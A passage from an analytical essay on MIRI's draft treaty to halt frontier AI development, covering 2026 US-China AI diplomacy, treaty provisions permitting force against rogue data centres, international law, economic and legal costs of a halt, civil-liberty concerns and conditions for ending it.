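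The French or Indian government could reasonably call this a two-power cartel. A French company would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for any training run above 10^22 FLOP, but French inspectors would have no say over American or Chinese runs. France could request an inspection in Nevada, but the United States could refuse it. India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and it might object to this one for similar reasons.

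MIRI's draft is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because its training limits apply equally to everyone, including the founders, while the NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. But everyone could keep their existing models, and the United States and China have most of the best ones. The founders could answer the charge of unfairness by giving other countries votes on the Council without vetoes, as the earlier draft by the book's treaty drafters did, but they would have to accept being outvoted.

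### What the two governments have agreed so far

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. Their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese one calls it AI. The next exchange was due by November. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

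MIRI's treaty would be a form of global governance, which the White House quickly ruled out for its talks with China. In *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, Stan (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, as saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement would extend a 2024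 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent also said American laboratories had to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models. That week the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own. If that continues, more of China's chips will come from factories that no foreign inspector has seen.

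China sounds more willing to cooperate. According to its account of the September talks, Xi told Trump that the two countries can jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). In 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. But preventing misuse is very different from halting development, and neither the statement nor the proposal commits China to a limit on training. China is also using open-source AI to win over other countries (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*), and MIRI's treaty would stop it from releasing better models.

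At the United Nations in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI company Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. *Statement*, a response from the Future of Life Institute (Aguirre, 2026), welcomed these calls but asked for practical measures, including a halt to AI that improves itself. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in his own speech. The 22 countries are only about a ninth of the UN's members, but they might support a treaty in which they had a real say.

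### How this compares with MIRI's first stage

MIRI's staged path starts with cheap steps that build trust. The two governments have taken some of them, at least in part.

| Step in the first stage | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Joint declaration by the two leaders on responsible AI | Matching announcements of a dialogue, but no joint set of principles |
| Agreement not to use AI for certain purposes | Bessent's account of a promise about military operations |
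| Promise not to be first to attack critical infrastructure with AI-driven cyberattacks | Absent from the September announcements and from Bessent's account |
| Tracking chips and sharing some of the results | American controls aimed at China, not a shared register |
| Research on verification | Under way among outside researchers |
| Talks with other interested governments | The 22-country declaration, while Washington opposes global rules |

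The two governments are still early in MIRI's first stage, although the incident channel belongs to the second. The steps they have taken would also suit two countries that intended to keep racing. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, set up a hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles. Before the September summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down but that they had plenty to discuss, and both summits have proved them right.

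Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A promise not to attack power grids or hospitals with AI would be a sensible next step, since neither country would have to slow its AI development. An agreement to notify each other before large training runs would be better evidence that they were moving towards limits on AI development, because each would have to reveal something its rival wanted to know.

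Better inspections alone would not bring the two governments much closer to a halt. Trump's stated objections are that regulation would hamper innovation and that whoever wins the race will win outright, not that China might cheat. In the model's terms, he talks like a leader who puts *p* below the line even when *q* is zero, so MIRI would have to persuade him that *p* is higher before its answers about cheating could matter.

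## Whether a halt should be enforced by force

If a government refuses to join a halt, or joins and cheats, the others have to decide how far they would go to stop it. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in 2023 that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a cluster of AI chips, the countries in it should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. Nuclear powers in the agreement, he argued, should accept some risk of such an exchange to make large training runs less likely.

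### How people read the TIME article

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted governments to threaten to "nuke" countries that continued to research advanced AI. At the White House, a reporter read out his prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and the press secretary laughed, according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*.

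Two days after the article appeared, Yudkowsky added a note saying that he had not proposed nuclear strikes. He meant that the allies should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate with them. He supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. Vice was therefore wrong about who would fire the nuclear weapons, but its headline was more accurate, because he did consider a nuclear war less bad than superintelligence.

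In another note, he said that every law ultimately rests on force, and that people who propose a law should say so openly so that others can judge whether the law justifies the force. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) distinguished legal force from individual violence. He argued that people can learn what a law requires and avoid punishment by obeying it, so a good law's force is "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". He wrote the essay after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. He argued that such attacks are wrong and also could not work, because if one company collapsed, others would buy the chips it would have used, and superintelligence would arrive only slightly later.

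### From a complaint to sanctions

The 2025 draft treaty turns the TIME proposal into legal rules. Under Article XI, any member that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too many. In five days, a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 40 times the treaty's limit but less than a tenth of the largest training runs of 2025.

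If the answer does not settle the matter, the member can take it to the Executive Council and request a challenge inspection. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the violator give up AI chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

### When the draft permits force

Article XII covers Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware and the facilities that support it. A member may take them against any country or group, inside or outside the agreement, if three conditions hold:

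- There is credible evidence that the target is trying to build or deploy superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to.
- The action is necessary and proportionate.
- Force is a last resort. Except in an emergency, the member must first try other approaches, such as trade sanctions, freezing assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

The attacker must publish a statement of its purpose, the activities and assets under attack, and the conditions under which it would stop. It must do this when it acts, or as soon as security permits. The attacker may not annex territory, overthrow the government or take resources, and should limit harm to civilians where practical. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ended, the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed its chips, or the attacker decides that the threat is over. Other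 members promise not to retaliate or treat a measured action as aggression. The Council reviews each action afterwards and can punish a member that misused the article.

The first condition is broader than it appears, because the draft treats any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A run costing little more than a million dollars could meet it. Bombing a university over such a run would surely be disproportionate, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether the strike was proportionate.

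No member needs approval before it uses force. India, for example, could join the agreement, bomb a data centre in Pakistan and defend its evidence later. The Council's review would do little to restrain the founders, the United States and China, which are also the two countries most able to use force. Because the Council decides by consensus, either could block a finding that it had cheated or had bombed another country without good reason.

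Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade members to wait for the Council's ruling. They accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security.

### Why MIRI wants the threat in writing

Most arms control treaties leave the possibility of force unstated. Scher and colleagues state it explicitly because they consider deterrence essential to the agreement, and because a written rule can limit what an attacker may do. They want even leaders who see superintelligence as a prize to expect that any attempt to build it would fail.

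Yudkowsky argues that vague threats cause wars. He cites one historical view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he took Britain's polite diplomatic language for weakness, and mentions a similar misunderstanding before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Clear warnings help, but these cases also show their limits. Britain publicly guaranteed Poland's independence five months before the invasion and signed a formal alliance a week before it, but Hitler doubted that Britain would fight. In January 1991 Saddam Hussein stayed in Kuwait despite a UN deadline and a huge army facing him. Article XII can make a threat clear, but other governments also have to believe it, and even if they do, they may refuse to give in.

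### The treaty as a wartime alliance

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a military alliance between rivals who face a common enemy. Athens and Sparta joined forces against Persia. Britain and the United States fought beside the Soviet Union against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to resist Japan. Members of such alliances accept burdens they would otherwise refuse. The United States spent more than 40% of its GDP on the Second World War at the war's peak, and MIRI expects a halt to cost far less.

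The essay says an alliance of this kind exists to defeat a threat, whereas the notes to Article XII rely on deterrence. MIRI expects some powerful states or companies to find the promise of unlimited wealth and power so attractive that they could not be deterred. In that case the coalition would have to make it physically impossible for them to build superintelligence.

MIRI admits that the comparison is imperfect, because the danger is less clear than an invading army and does not come from a hostile state. The most likely builders of superintelligence, the United States and China, would also be the alliance's own leaders, so members would have to inspect one another, which the alliance against Japan did not require. Wartime alliances also tend to be short, while a halt might have to last for decades. The Chinese alliance was breaking down by 1941, and the civil war resumed soon after Japan's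 defeat.

A reader commenting under *The Coalition* argues that it would be very risky for the United States and China to use force against each other, but much less risky for them to use it against countries further behind. The wartime comparison works better for the second case, where the two would be acting together against someone else.

### What international law permits

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Article XII relies on Article 51 and says that self-defence may require pre-emptive action.

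Lawyers disagree about how early self-defence can begin. On the strictest reading, an attack must already have started. Many governments accept a somewhat wider rule, under which a state may strike first if an attack is so close that it leaves no other choice and no time to deliberate. This rule goes back to an 1837 raid on the American steamer *Caroline*. The widest reading allows force against dangers that are still developing. The United States adopted a version of it in 2002, but most states reject it. In 2004 a panel of experts appointed by the UN secretary-general concluded that a state could act alone against an imminent attack, but should take a more distant threat to the Security Council.

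Striking a half-built data centre is hard to justify under any but the widest reading of self-defence, because the data centre is not an armed attack and its owner may not want to harm anyone. MIRI could reply that the *Caroline* rule assumes a victim who can see the attack coming, whereas a superintelligence might give no warning. That is a good argument for changing the law, but the "longstanding precedent" that Article XII cites is for self-defence in general, not for striking this early.

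The members could not solve this problem by agreeing among themselves, because a treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that never signed it, and the UN Charter overrides any conflicting treaty. Members could perhaps consent in advance to the use of force on their own territory, though lawyers dispute whether that consent would still hold if a member later withdrew it.

The Security Council offers a lawful way to act against outsiders, because it can authorise force against any threat to peace. The United States and China both have vetoes there, so an agreement between them would remove two of the biggest obstacles, but Britain, France and Russia would also have to refrain from using theirs. Article XII lists an appeal to the Council among the steps that should come before force, but it does not require the Council's approval. The Council could not authorise a strike on one of its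 five permanent members, since that country would veto it.

### What earlier attacks achieved

MIRI's precedents are attacks on the weapons programmes of Iraq and Iran.

| Attack | Estimated delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Disputed | Iraq began a secret weapons programme |
| Stuxnet worm attack on Iran, found in 2010 | 18 months to two years, according to US officials; less, according to many analysts | Iran replaced its centrifuges and later accepted limits in a 2015 deal |
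| US and British bombing of Iraq (Desert Fox), 1998 | One to two years for missiles, according to US commanders | Inspectors stayed out for four years |
| Israeli and US strikes on Iran, June 2025 | About six months, according to US intelligence | Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed sites |

Yudkowsky thinks that without Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the Iraqi programme, found that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons, and that the attack led Saddam to start a secret programme which brought Iraq close to a bomb within a decade. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the secret programme. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

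Desert Fox also shows that using force can interrupt inspections. UN inspectors left Iraq just before the bombing and did not return until late 2002. For those four years, other governments knew much less about Iraq's weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove stockpiles that turned out not to exist.

The strikes on Iran are the most recent test. The US Defense Intelligence Agency first thought they had set Iran back "maybe a few months", while President Trump said they had "obliterated" the programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*. The Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years, Middle East Eye reported. Part of the disagreement came from people answering different questions. Rebuilding a whole nuclear programme takes longer than making one weapon from what is left, as CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key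 Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* points out.

US intelligence agencies estimated that Iran would have needed three to six months to build a single nuclear weapon before the strikes, and nine months to a year after them, according to Middle East Eye. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. Two months later the estimate was still nine months to a year, partly because American forces had mostly avoided nuclear targets, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say*.

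Other governments lost much of their knowledge of Iran's nuclear program in exchange for those six months. Before the strikes, international inspectors regularly visited Iran's main enrichment plants and reported no diversion of uranium (Arms Control Association, *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes*). Since the strikes, Iran has kept inspectors out of every bombed site (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). By June 2026 they had no information about the stockpile of enriched uranium (Associated Press, *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war*, 2026). They estimate that Iran still has enough for up to ten bombs if it enriches the material further (Ynetnews, *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*). They have never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 (Reuters,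 *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

Israel's destruction of a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007 is a better example for MIRI, but the draft does not cite it. Syria did not rebuild the reactor or strike back. Israel said nothing officially for more than ten years, which probably made it easier for Syria's president to ignore the attack without looking weak. Article XII's public statement would make it harder for a country to ignore an attack in this way, although the delay it allows for security reasons might help.

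### Whether strikes would delay AI for longer

An attack on an AI project could cause a longer delay than the attacks on Iran did, because most countries cannot make advanced AI chips the way Iran could make its own centrifuges. MIRI's Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition that controlled chips, chip factories and cloud computing could restrain countries that never sign a halt agreement. If such a country lost its only large data centre, it could not simply buy another.

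But Iran also had uranium that it could move, and a trained AI model is even easier to move because it can be sent over a network. Researchers would also still know the methods used to train it. Bombing the chips would stop a training run in progress but do little about a finished model with copies elsewhere, so the coalition would need to act early, when its evidence was likely to be weakest.

Force is therefore most likely to work against a country with a few large data centres and no chip industry. Such a country is also vulnerable to an embargo, which carries much less risk of war. China has a growing chip industry, and the United States could rebuild with help from its allies. An attack on either might delay AI development there by some months and would probably end inspections, as happened in Iran.

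### Threatening a country with nuclear weapons

None of the countries in MIRI's precedents had nuclear weapons when they were attacked. Yudkowsky's hardest example is North Korea, which he says has about 50 bombs. He proposes that if North Korea built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, the United States and China should warn it to shut the site down and, if it refused, destroy the site with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, because its government would not survive the consequences.

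His view has some historical support. India bombed targets in Pakistan in 2019 and again in 2025, and neither side used nuclear weapons. But both crises were dangerous, and India was not trying to take away something Pakistan's leaders thought would decide their country's future. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994, before North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon, but chose to negotiate.

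A rough calculation shows when such a threat would be believable. Suppose a data centre would cause human extinction with probability *p* if nobody interfered, and a strike would prevent this with probability *s*. Suppose the strike also has a probability *r* of causing a nuclear war that kills *D* billion people. With eight billion people alive, the strike saves more lives than it costs, on average, if

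8*sp* > *rD*

| Leader's view of the data centre | Highest acceptable risk of a nuclear war that kills 1 billion | The same, if it kills 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 10%, *s* = 50% | 40% | 10% |
| *p* = 1%, *s* = 25% | 2% | 0.5% |

The numbers are only an illustration, and the formula leaves out future generations and people killed by the strike itself. Still, its result depends heavily on how dangerous a leader believes one particular data centre to be. A leader who shared MIRI's fears could sincerely threaten North Korea, but one who thought the danger small would be bluffing, and the North Koreans might well guess that.

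MIRI therefore has to win the argument about extinction before the threats it proposes can deter anyone. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* makes the same point when it asks the great powers to show that they fear superintelligence more than they dislike using force. Trump could not make that threat convincingly, because he talks of winning the AI race and a rival would assume that he wanted to destroy a competitor.

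### Whether enforcement could start the war

Vice's strongest objection was that an American strike on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, "would start a war, full stop". Such a war could kill billions, and critics consider that danger far more certain than extinction by AI. They fear that a treaty would give countries new reasons to fight.

MIRI answers that states already attack programmes they fear, and that Article XII would at least set conditions for an attack and make them known to everyone in advance. Without an agreement, great powers that come to fear superintelligence may sabotage one another's projects with less information and no agreed limits. MIRI also thinks humanity would probably survive a war but not a misaligned superintelligence.

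This is a reasonable answer to critics who compare the treaty with a peaceful world, since an uncontrolled race could also end in war. It is a weaker answer to the risk of error. The evidence against Iraq in 2003 looked credible to many governments but was wrong. Evidence about AI would often be harder to interpret, because a hidden data centre might be running climate simulations. Allowing governments to act alone also makes it easier for them to present an attack they wanted for other reasons as a Protective Action.

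The drafters could reduce these dangers by requiring both founders, the United States and China, to approve any military strike on a third country, while letting any member impose sanctions or stop chip shipments on its own. Each founder would then have to persuade the other with its evidence before attacking. The requirement would slow the response in an emergency, but two governments that both feared superintelligence could decide quickly, and a joint threat would frighten a country like North Korea far more than a threat from one of them.

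It would not help if one founder suspected the other, because neither would approve an attack on itself. The suspicious government could still cut off trade, leave the agreement or restart its own AI development. If it bombed its rival instead, it could hardly rely on the rival's promise not to retaliate.

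## What a halt would cost in money and liberty

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI abilities, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and giving up the American lead in AI. They say it could also expose secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They put no figures on any of this. Companies could go on selling the models they already have, so the people who would lose most are those who have invested their money or careers in better ones.

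### Who would pay

AI developers would still have customers, but without new models they would have to compete mainly on price, including against free models only a few months behind. Much of a developer's market value depends on products it has not built yet.

Chip makers could sell replacements for ageing chips and enough new ones for what Article VI calls "modest expansion". If chips last five years, replacements would be about a fifth of the existing stock each year. Companies bought about 60% of that stock in the past twelve months, so sales would fall by roughly two-thirds. The ban on designing better chips would also remove a reason to replace old ones early.

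Data-centre construction would shrink too. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast that nine American and Chinese cloud companies will spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. A halt would make much of the 2027 spending pointless, but companies could not escape all of it, because five of the largest have already committed more than $3 trillion to future leases, buildings, energy and equipment, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026).

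A halt would quickly affect construction workers. Goldman Sachs estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs above the normal trend (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The Chinese financial site CFi.cn (2026) points out that these jobs would end anyway once the buildings were finished. Goldman also counts 208,000 layoffs that companies have blamed on AI since May 2023. A halt would not bring those jobs back, because the models that replaced the workers would still be running.

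The roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies would have to change fields or work on permitted applications. MIRI notes that a well-funded university laboratory has about sixteen H100s, the largest cluster an owner could keep unmonitored. Such a laboratory might keep its machines but could not use them for banned research.

Under a halt, users would lose only future improvements. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that evidence of productivity gains at work is still scarce, and only a quarter of American businesses use AI. Many companies could therefore gain more from learning to use today's models than they have gained so far.

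### What a pause might do to share prices

Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, while he was the White House's AI adviser, attacked efforts to slow AI for "all the damage that would do to our economic growth". To estimate part of that damage, Bayesian Investor, who was worried about his own shares, modelled a two-year international pause starting in 2028 in *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026). He assumes that spending on training falls by 90%, that AI improves at a fifth of its normal speed, and that investors expect development to resume in 2030 under rules that halve the speed of progress.

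| Sector | Assumed value before the pause | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | $3 trillion | 69% | 64% |
| Chip companies | $8 trillion | 56% | 50% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | 44% | 34% |
| Large cloud companies | $22 trillion | 34% | 24% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | 12% | 1% |
| Total | $72 trillion | 28% | 18% |

Other assumptions give an immediate fall of 19% to 36%. For comparison, the S&P 500 fell by about a third in early 2020 and by more than half between 2007 and 2009.

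Most of the $20 trillion lost in this model is the value of future profits that investors expected. The model assumes the economy would be growing by 30% a year in 2040 without a pause. If investors in 2028 expect much slower growth, they will have less to lose. A four-year pause looks only slightly worse than a one-year pause because the model assumes strong growth afterwards, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of a halt lasting decades.

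Some of the remaining loss would be a transfer. According to a comment under *Financial Costs of an AI Pause*, money that leaves AI goes to the next-best investment. In the table, the rest of the market nearly recovers within a year. Electricity, builders and engineers would also become available to other industries. In the model, interest rates in 2029 are 7% with a pause and 11% without one. The lower rate would hurt lenders but help people with mortgages. The waste would be half-finished data centres and specialised equipment with no other use.

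The change could still cause a recession if it came suddenly. The Richmond Fed, one of America's regional central banks, finds that AI investment has contributed more to economic growth than the dot-com boom did. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a paper published by Vanderbilt University, warns that a collapse in AI investment could resemble the 2008 financial crisis, partly because companies have financed their investments in ways outsiders can't easily see. AI investment could collapse even without a treaty, so a government should not count all the damage from a crash as a cost of the halt. But it would be wise to prepare support for banks and builders before announcing a halt.

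### Growth that might never come

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates what an economy would give up in the long run by restricting AI. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of 2025 to 2045, comparing two scenarios. In "Tool World", AI only helps human workers. In "Agent World", it can replace workers and researchers and make copies of itself. Average growth was 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, whose economy was about 3.6 times as large by 2045. The median gap was smaller, at 2.6 percentage points, because a few simulations with explosive growth raised the average. A halt would look roughly like Tool World, except that general-purpose tools would stop improving.

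Agent World assumes that researchers have solved alignment and leaves out mass unemployment and energy shortages, so its growth is closer to a best case than a forecast. Sytsma calculates that the safety of Tool World would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP to make up for the lost growth through 2045. If the gap in growth continued after that, it would have to be worth 2.4 to 7.7 times a year's GDP.

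*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) offers a way to compare those sums with a risk of death. Jones estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of dying is worth about $100,000 to each person, a little more than a year's American GDP per head. At that value, Sytsma's figures through 2045 are equivalent to cutting extinction risk by roughly 1 to 2.5 percentage points, and his longer-term figures to cutting it by about 2 to 7 points. A halt that removed most of a 10% risk would be worth its economic cost even at the top of that range. The choice would be much closer for someone who puts the risk at 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey. These calculations leave out future generations and the lives that better medicine might save.

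Economists disagree widely about how much AI will add to economic growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found forecasts that AI would add between 0.1% and 30% to annual growth over the next decade. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* describes a survey in which economists disagreed more about how a given level of AI ability would affect the economy than about how fast AI would improve. If the low forecasts are right, a halt would sacrifice little growth.

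Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *Economic Growth in the Age of Transformative AI*, agree with Jones that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies spending heavily on safety. Neither paper shows that a halt is the best way to improve safety.

### Whether the government would owe compensation

The US Constitution's Takings Clause guarantees "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use (Congressional Research Service, *The Takings Clause of the Constitution*, 2023). Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use this power to buy chips that would have to be moved. But under their draft most large data centres would stay in private hands, and it is harder to say what the government would owe an owner who keeps the property but can no longer use it as planned.

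Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, describes the two tests courts use to decide whether a regulation is a taking. If a rule removes all economically beneficial use of a property, the government may owe compensation automatically. Otherwise, judges consider how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations, and how closely it resembles an outright seizure. An owner who could still rent out chips to run old models would probably not qualify for compensation under the first test and would have an uncertain case under the second. The owner would have a stronger claim if inspectors ordered the chips switched off indefinitely.

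Developers might do better by suing over their trade secrets. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and AI companies rely on secrecy to protect their weights and methods. The draft would require a company to show all its training code to an agency that shares information with Beijing. Musser's article concerns laws that make companies publish their secrets, but a company could argue that showing them to a foreign rival also destroys their value.

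The government would have several defences. Courts have sometimes refused compensation for property taken in an emergency, and *Per Se Non-Takings*, a law review article, finds a surprisingly wide range of cases in which owners automatically get nothing. The government's position would weaken as a halt went on, however. The law firm Vorys advises data-centre developers that their claims may be stronger if officials keep extending a temporary ban. Courts may soon offer some guidance, since a developer is seeking $100 million from a Texas county over its data-centre moratorium, according to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026).

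Congress could reduce the legal risk by sending disputes to arbitration. Musser notes that the Supreme Court accepted such a system for pesticide companies, while an appeals court struck down a tobacco law that offered no way to claim compensation. But no government could protect shareholders completely, because the $20 trillion fall in Bayesian Investor's model is nearly two-thirds of America's annual output. Any compensation would also shift the cost of the halt from investors to taxpayers without reducing it.

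### Research, speech and searches

Money can compensate shareholders more easily than it can compensate scientists who are no longer allowed to discuss their work. The research ban covers publishing and teaching as well as experiments. The interviews and job checks that enforce it would also apply to people who did nothing illegal but worked on AI before the ban.

Scher and colleagues write that penalties "may need to be severe". They cite the fines and prison terms in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and suggest in a footnote that governments might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Such penalties might suit someone who knowingly endangers everyone, but the same ban would cover a student who posts a more efficient training method online.

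Their main precedent for restricting publication is the 1946 Act's rule that information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the start, known as the "born secret" doctrine. In 1979 the government sued The Progressive, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, and a judge blocked the article for about six months. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional, and the question remains open.

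A ban on publishing AI research would probably be harder to defend. The judge in 1979 could see why a bomb design was dangerous, but a paper on training methods might help hospitals as much as anyone trying to build superintelligence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A treaty would not remove the problem, because it cannot override the Bill of Rights. The government would have a stronger legal position if it refused to fund dangerous research and restricted the experiments themselves, since running a model on thousands of chips is harder to defend as speech than publishing a paper.

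Inspections raise a similar conflict. The draft gives a country 24 hours to let inspectors into a suspected site, which could be a private office or laboratory. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Senate insisted on a search warrant whenever an owner refused entry. American judges would have to rule quickly to meet the draft's deadline, and they might sometimes refuse a warrant.

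### Who would control the agency

The greatest fear is that the people in charge would abuse their power. The Coalition Technical Body would know where the important chips were, what they were doing and who understood how to use them. It could grant exceptions to some organisations and refuse them to others. A government that captured it could call a critic's work banned research, deny computing power to an opposition group's supporters, or secretly exempt its own security services. One of the two governments in charge would be a one-party state that already censors its citizens. The body would also keep details of its model tests secret by default, which would make abuse harder to notice.

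Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse central control of chips, monitoring of training and tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is far more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little to stop them from ruling permanently. By comparison, governments already spy on their citizens, inspect nuclear plants and restrict some research. Scher and colleagues think shared control, narrow powers and openness about how officials use them would limit abuse.

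This is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its makers could control it. But it is an odd argument for MIRI to rely on, because MIRI expects those makers to lose control and die with everyone else.

The reply does little to persuade people who doubt that superintelligence is near. If they are right, the surveillance and censorship would start at once without preventing an imminent dictatorship. The economic cost would be lower, because weaker AI would have produced less growth, but the halt would restrict liberty just as much.

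MIRI could make the plan more acceptable to these doubters by adding protections. The surveillance powers could expire every few years unless legislatures voted to renew them. Researchers could challenge a ban before an independent court, and the agency could publish every exception it granted. The draft largely leaves domestic legal protections to each member, which would do little to reassure a researcher in China.

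## How long a halt should last and how it could end

MIRI's draft treaty has no end date, and the drawbacks of a halt grow with its length. Scher and colleagues say the treaty might have to stay in force for decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. Mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power would also take years to deal with. Governments should therefore prepare for a long halt, even if they later decide that a shorter one is enough.

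Barnett and Scher write that a shorter pause of five years "might reduce risk substantially compared to the current race" but might not be enough. They warn that the field lacks even a theoretical plan for solving the known safety problems with confidence, so nobody can promise quick progress.

### The conditions for lifting it

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

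- Alignment researchers have a record, years long, of solving problems in their field.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.
- A single project under global monitoring develops AI with due caution.

These conditions appear in the drafters' explanation of the treaty, not in its articles. The drafters give no test for any of them, and do not say how many years of success would be enough or which experts would have to agree. The demand for a long record is also hard to reconcile with MIRI's own argument. During a halt, researchers could build that record only on systems too weak to take over, and MIRI holds that success with weak systems may not carry over to a superintelligence. It would be more convincing if researchers correctly predicted, year after year, how each slightly stronger model would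 behave. Gathering that evidence would require starting the monitored project well before the experts could agree.

Ending the ban would require an amendment, which either the United States or China could block. A government that was behind in AI when the halt began might prefer to keep the ban in place. A gradual exit would be easier, because the Coalition Technical Body can propose higher training limits without an amendment and allow supervised runs above them. Either government could still veto both.

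### What people would do with the time

Barnett and Scher admit that a halt is not a complete strategy, but say that decisions about how to use a long halt can mostly wait. Besides the international project, they mention as options kinds of AI that might be easier to make safe, whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain as software), and raising human intelligence.

Yudkowsky is most interested in the last of these. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of their book's online supplement, he and Soares write that alignment does not look unsolvable, but they think today's researchers are not intelligent enough for their confidence in a solution to be good evidence that it works. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes Yudkowsky and Soares's plan as a "crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses".

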